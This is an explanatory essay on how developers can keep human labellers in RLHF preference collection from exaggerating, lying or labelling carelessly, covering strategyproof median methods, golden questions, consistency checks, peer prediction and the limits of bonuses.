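A labeller can exaggerate even if she only clicks on one of two answers. Suppose she mildly prefers short answers and would honestly choose the shorter one three times out of four. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a score gap of about 1.1. If she instead chooses the shorter one 99 times out of 100, the gap becomes ln(99), about 4.6. A developer who averages her scores with other people's will then give her taste about four times as much weight.

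*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that under one form of averaging, whatever a labeller reports, she would do better to report a stronger version of it, so she has no optimal report.

Ordinary reward models have a similar weakness, according to a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues described in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). When a developer pools labels from people who want different things, the fitted scores work like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. A labeller can therefore help her favourite by voting against its strongest rival, even when she prefers that rival to the answer it is paired with.

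*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who deliberately misreport their preferences. Each labeller values an answer by adding up its features, such as brevity and warmth, with her own weight on each. The developer wants the model that gives the labellers the most total value, but sees only their choices between pairs of answers. A labeller can misreport by choosing as if she had different weights.

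One of their proofs uses an example with two labellers. Suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. Style A is worth 1 in total and B only 0.75, so the developer chooses A if both labellers are honest. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, she cancels out the second labeller's preference for warmth. The developer then sees only a preference for brevity and chooses B. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

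Preventing labellers from gaining by lying can greatly reduce the total value they get from the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves only 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof draws on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes are possible and voters can have any preferences, the only rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always gives the same voter her way. Suppose each of three labellers has a favourite style worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise is worth 2.97 in total, but a rule that obeys one labeller will choose her favourite, which is worth 1 in total.

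### Why a median resists exaggeration

The worst case assumes that labellers can have any preferences. If the developer is setting a single number, and each labeller wants it as close as possible to her own ideal, taking the median of their reported ideals is strategyproof.

Suppose three labellers want a model's level of caution to be 20, 30 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. If all three are honest, the mean and the median are both 30. If the third reports 70 instead of 40, the mean rises to 40, which is what she wanted, but the median is still 30. She can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which takes it further from 40.

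Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features:

1. The developer estimates each labeller's weights separately from her own labels.
2. Each estimate gets a margin of error, which is narrower for labellers who have judged more pairs.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the labellers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
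4. The developer chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

This scheme is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in its first step. It is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates contain errors that a labeller might exploit by lying. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each labeller judges, so quadrupling n halves it.

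The proof assumes that the model can change any feature without affecting the others. This rules out the conflict between styles A and B, where more brevity meant less warmth. The method also doesn't account for how strongly a minority feels. If the weights on warmth are 1, 1 and −10, the median is 1 and the model becomes as warm as possible, although the third labeller loses far more than the others gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss disappears with enough labellers and labels, but this requires the median weight to approach the mean, which won't happen if a few people feel much more strongly than the rest.

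The method needs many labels from each person. Part of its error bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of pairs each one judges. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each must judge four times as many pairs to keep that part constant. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data contain only about 25 judgments per person. The results are theoretical, and the researchers leave rewards that aren't simple weighted sums to future work.

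A developer could also charge for influence. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction, each participant pays for the loss her report causes others. The labeller who pretended to dislike warmth would pay 0.5 for a gain of 0.25. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals of this kind for combining several parties' reward models, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the idea to allocating resources. Charges might suit companies that jointly train a model, but crowd workers would probably not agree to pay for giving their opinions. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead offers a scheme, also theoretical, that weights workers over time so that honest ones end up with more influence or pay.

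This work shows that labellers could gain by lying, but not that they do. A crowd worker who supplies a few dozen labels out of tens of thousands has little influence and may never learn how the developer combines them. Carelessness is probably more common than lying in paid labelling, though an organised group with strong political views might be worth guarding against.

### Questions with known answers

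The usual remedy for carelessness is to hide questions with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to people who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 people on the recruitment site Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine cases, two of which were golden questions. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

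Forty-five people saw two golden questions that looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
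| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better. But with two small groups and seven questions each, the difference between 11 and 7 points could easily be chance. The instructions may also have confused people. One told them to select an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online, although the task was to choose the safer answer.

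The experiment shows that golden questions can identify better labellers. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not hold for less clear-cut ones.

The researchers recommend golden questions with very certain answers, because a "wrong" answer to a close call may just be a different opinion. They take candidates from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts could check these. Without that check, labellers earn the bonus by agreeing with the reward model, even where it has learned a bias from earlier labellers. A labeller who gets easy questions right may also still guess on hard ones.

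Labellers may also do just enough to pass. In the researchers' theory, when a test with a fixed pass mark becomes more reliable, a labeller lowers her effort towards that mark because she no longer needs a margin for bad luck. The developer does worse than if it could observe effort directly, and this shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is now the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half.

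*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea for ordinary users, who have no contract and earn no bonus. Its method shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. The method can't distinguish a careless user from one who likes the weaker model's style.

### Asking the same labeller twice

A developer can do without known answers by repeating questions and rewarding consistency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with having an expert check the work. They model a careless labeller as answering some items by coin toss.

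If 72% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, a labeller who always takes care will agree with a careful expert about 60% of the time, because their tastes often differ. A labeller who tosses a coin on a fifth of the items will agree about 58% of the time. Detecting such a small difference takes many checks. On three of the four real datasets studied, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per labeller.

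If a careful person repeats her own choice 95% of the time, the coin-tosser will do so 86% of the time, which is much easier to detect. But careful people may be less consistent. In the small test described earlier, people repeated their choices after three days only 68% of the time. If a careful labeller can do no better, the coin-tosser will repeat choices about 64% of the time, and most of the advantage disappears.

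Consistency is also easy to fake. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeated question without reading either answer, even if the developer swaps their order. Liu, Wang and colleagues based their comparison on theory and calculations from existing data, and didn't test how people respond when consistency earns them money.

In their theory, paying in proportion to measured quality works better than paying a single bonus for passing a threshold. With proportional pay, the developer's shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter.

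### Paying according to other people's answers

Peer prediction pays a labeller according to how her answers relate to those of other labellers. The simplest version pays for agreement, which can penalise someone who notices what others miss. Suppose a labeller finds a subtle danger in a model's answer and thinks a colleague has only a 30% chance of spotting it too. She expects a 70% chance of matching the colleague and being paid if she calls the answer safe, but only a 30% chance if she calls it unsafe.

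In 2005, Miller and colleagues proposed treating a labeller's report as a forecast of a colleague's report, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains. Suppose the developer knows that a colleague flags 30% of the answers that another labeller has found unsafe and 5% of those found safe. A report of "unsafe" then counts as a forecast that the colleague has a 30% chance of flagging the answer, and a report of "safe" counts as a forecast of 5%. The developer pays the labeller more when the forecast's squared error is smaller. If she has found the answer unsafe, she believes the chance is 30%, so she expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports honestly and 0.27 if she doesn't.

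Labellers do best by being honest if the others are honest too, but honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone calls every answer safe without reading it, nobody gains by being the only one to read, and everyone may earn at least as much as honest labellers would. The method also requires the developer to know the probabilities. Bayesian truth serum, a related method, also asks labellers to predict other people's answers, which makes the task harder.

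Later schemes suit comparisons better. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses two other people's reports to set a bonus and a penalty for each comparison. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks people to rank several items, then pays each person for every pair that she and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. If she ranks three answers A, B, C and her peer ranks them A, C, B, she is paid for two of the three pairs.

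Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a labeller's best response to honest peers if two conditions hold. The items must be indistinguishable before anyone reads them, and each person must be more likely to see a pair in its true order than in reverse. A labeller who finds A better than B then has no reason to expect her peer to disagree. Honesty is also at least as likely as lying to earn her any given amount or more, so it suits people who dislike risk.

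Those conditions fail when labellers share a visible bias or have different tastes. Suppose a labeller thinks the shorter answer is better but knows that 80% of her peers choose the longer one. She will match a peer 80% of the time if she lies and 20% if she tells the truth. If many labellers lie for this reason, their measured agreement will rise while the labels get worse.

Both papers tested their schemes on existing data about people's sushi preferences rather than by paying new labellers. Some settings may have no workable payment. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) analyses a scheme with a reward and a penalty, and finds cases where no ratio between the two makes people willing both to take part and to report what they see.

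### What pay can't fix

Experiments on related tasks suggest that bonuses have mixed effects even when the researcher knows the right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's labels on tables of emissions. Offering the top performers extra pay made no meaningful difference to the quality of the checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that when people made decisions with AI help, a uniform bonus could misdirect their effort, while bonuses on the cases where human judgment was most useful improved accuracy. Few experiments seem to have randomly varied the pay of people who label preferences.

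A scheme is more likely to work if it matches the source of the error:

| Source of error | What may help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to steer the model | Medians, charges for influence | Medians ignore strong minority preferences |
| Carelessness | Known-answer questions, repeated questions, peer prediction | People can pass some checks with a simple rule |
| Lack of knowledge | Guidance, search tools, experts | People may trust a tool too much |
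| Shared bias | Known answers from independent fact checks | Paying for agreement rewards the bias |
| No settled preference | A "don't know" option | Paying for consistency rewards an invented rule |

Wen and colleagues paid judges more for correct verdicts, but the judges still accepted many wrong answers from the trained models. Stronger incentives don't help much if labellers can't recognise an error in the time they have.

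Giving labellers more information can have a larger effect. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label similar sets of pairs with different amounts of information and help. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. Guidelines and notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 3.2.

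Labellers' accuracy also depends on what an assisting tool shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI checker 87.7%. When people checked only the sentences on which the AI was least confident, and saw the search results and quotations it had found, the combined accuracy of people and AI was 91.3%. Also showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Even the quotations stopped helping once people had more practice.

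Paying a labeller can't give her a settled preference either, and it may hide that she lacks one. If she has no view on which of two greetings is better, a bonus for consistency gives her a reason to invent a rule, such as always choosing the one with an exclamation mark. Her labels will then pass the repeat test, and the reward model will learn to reward exclamation marks.
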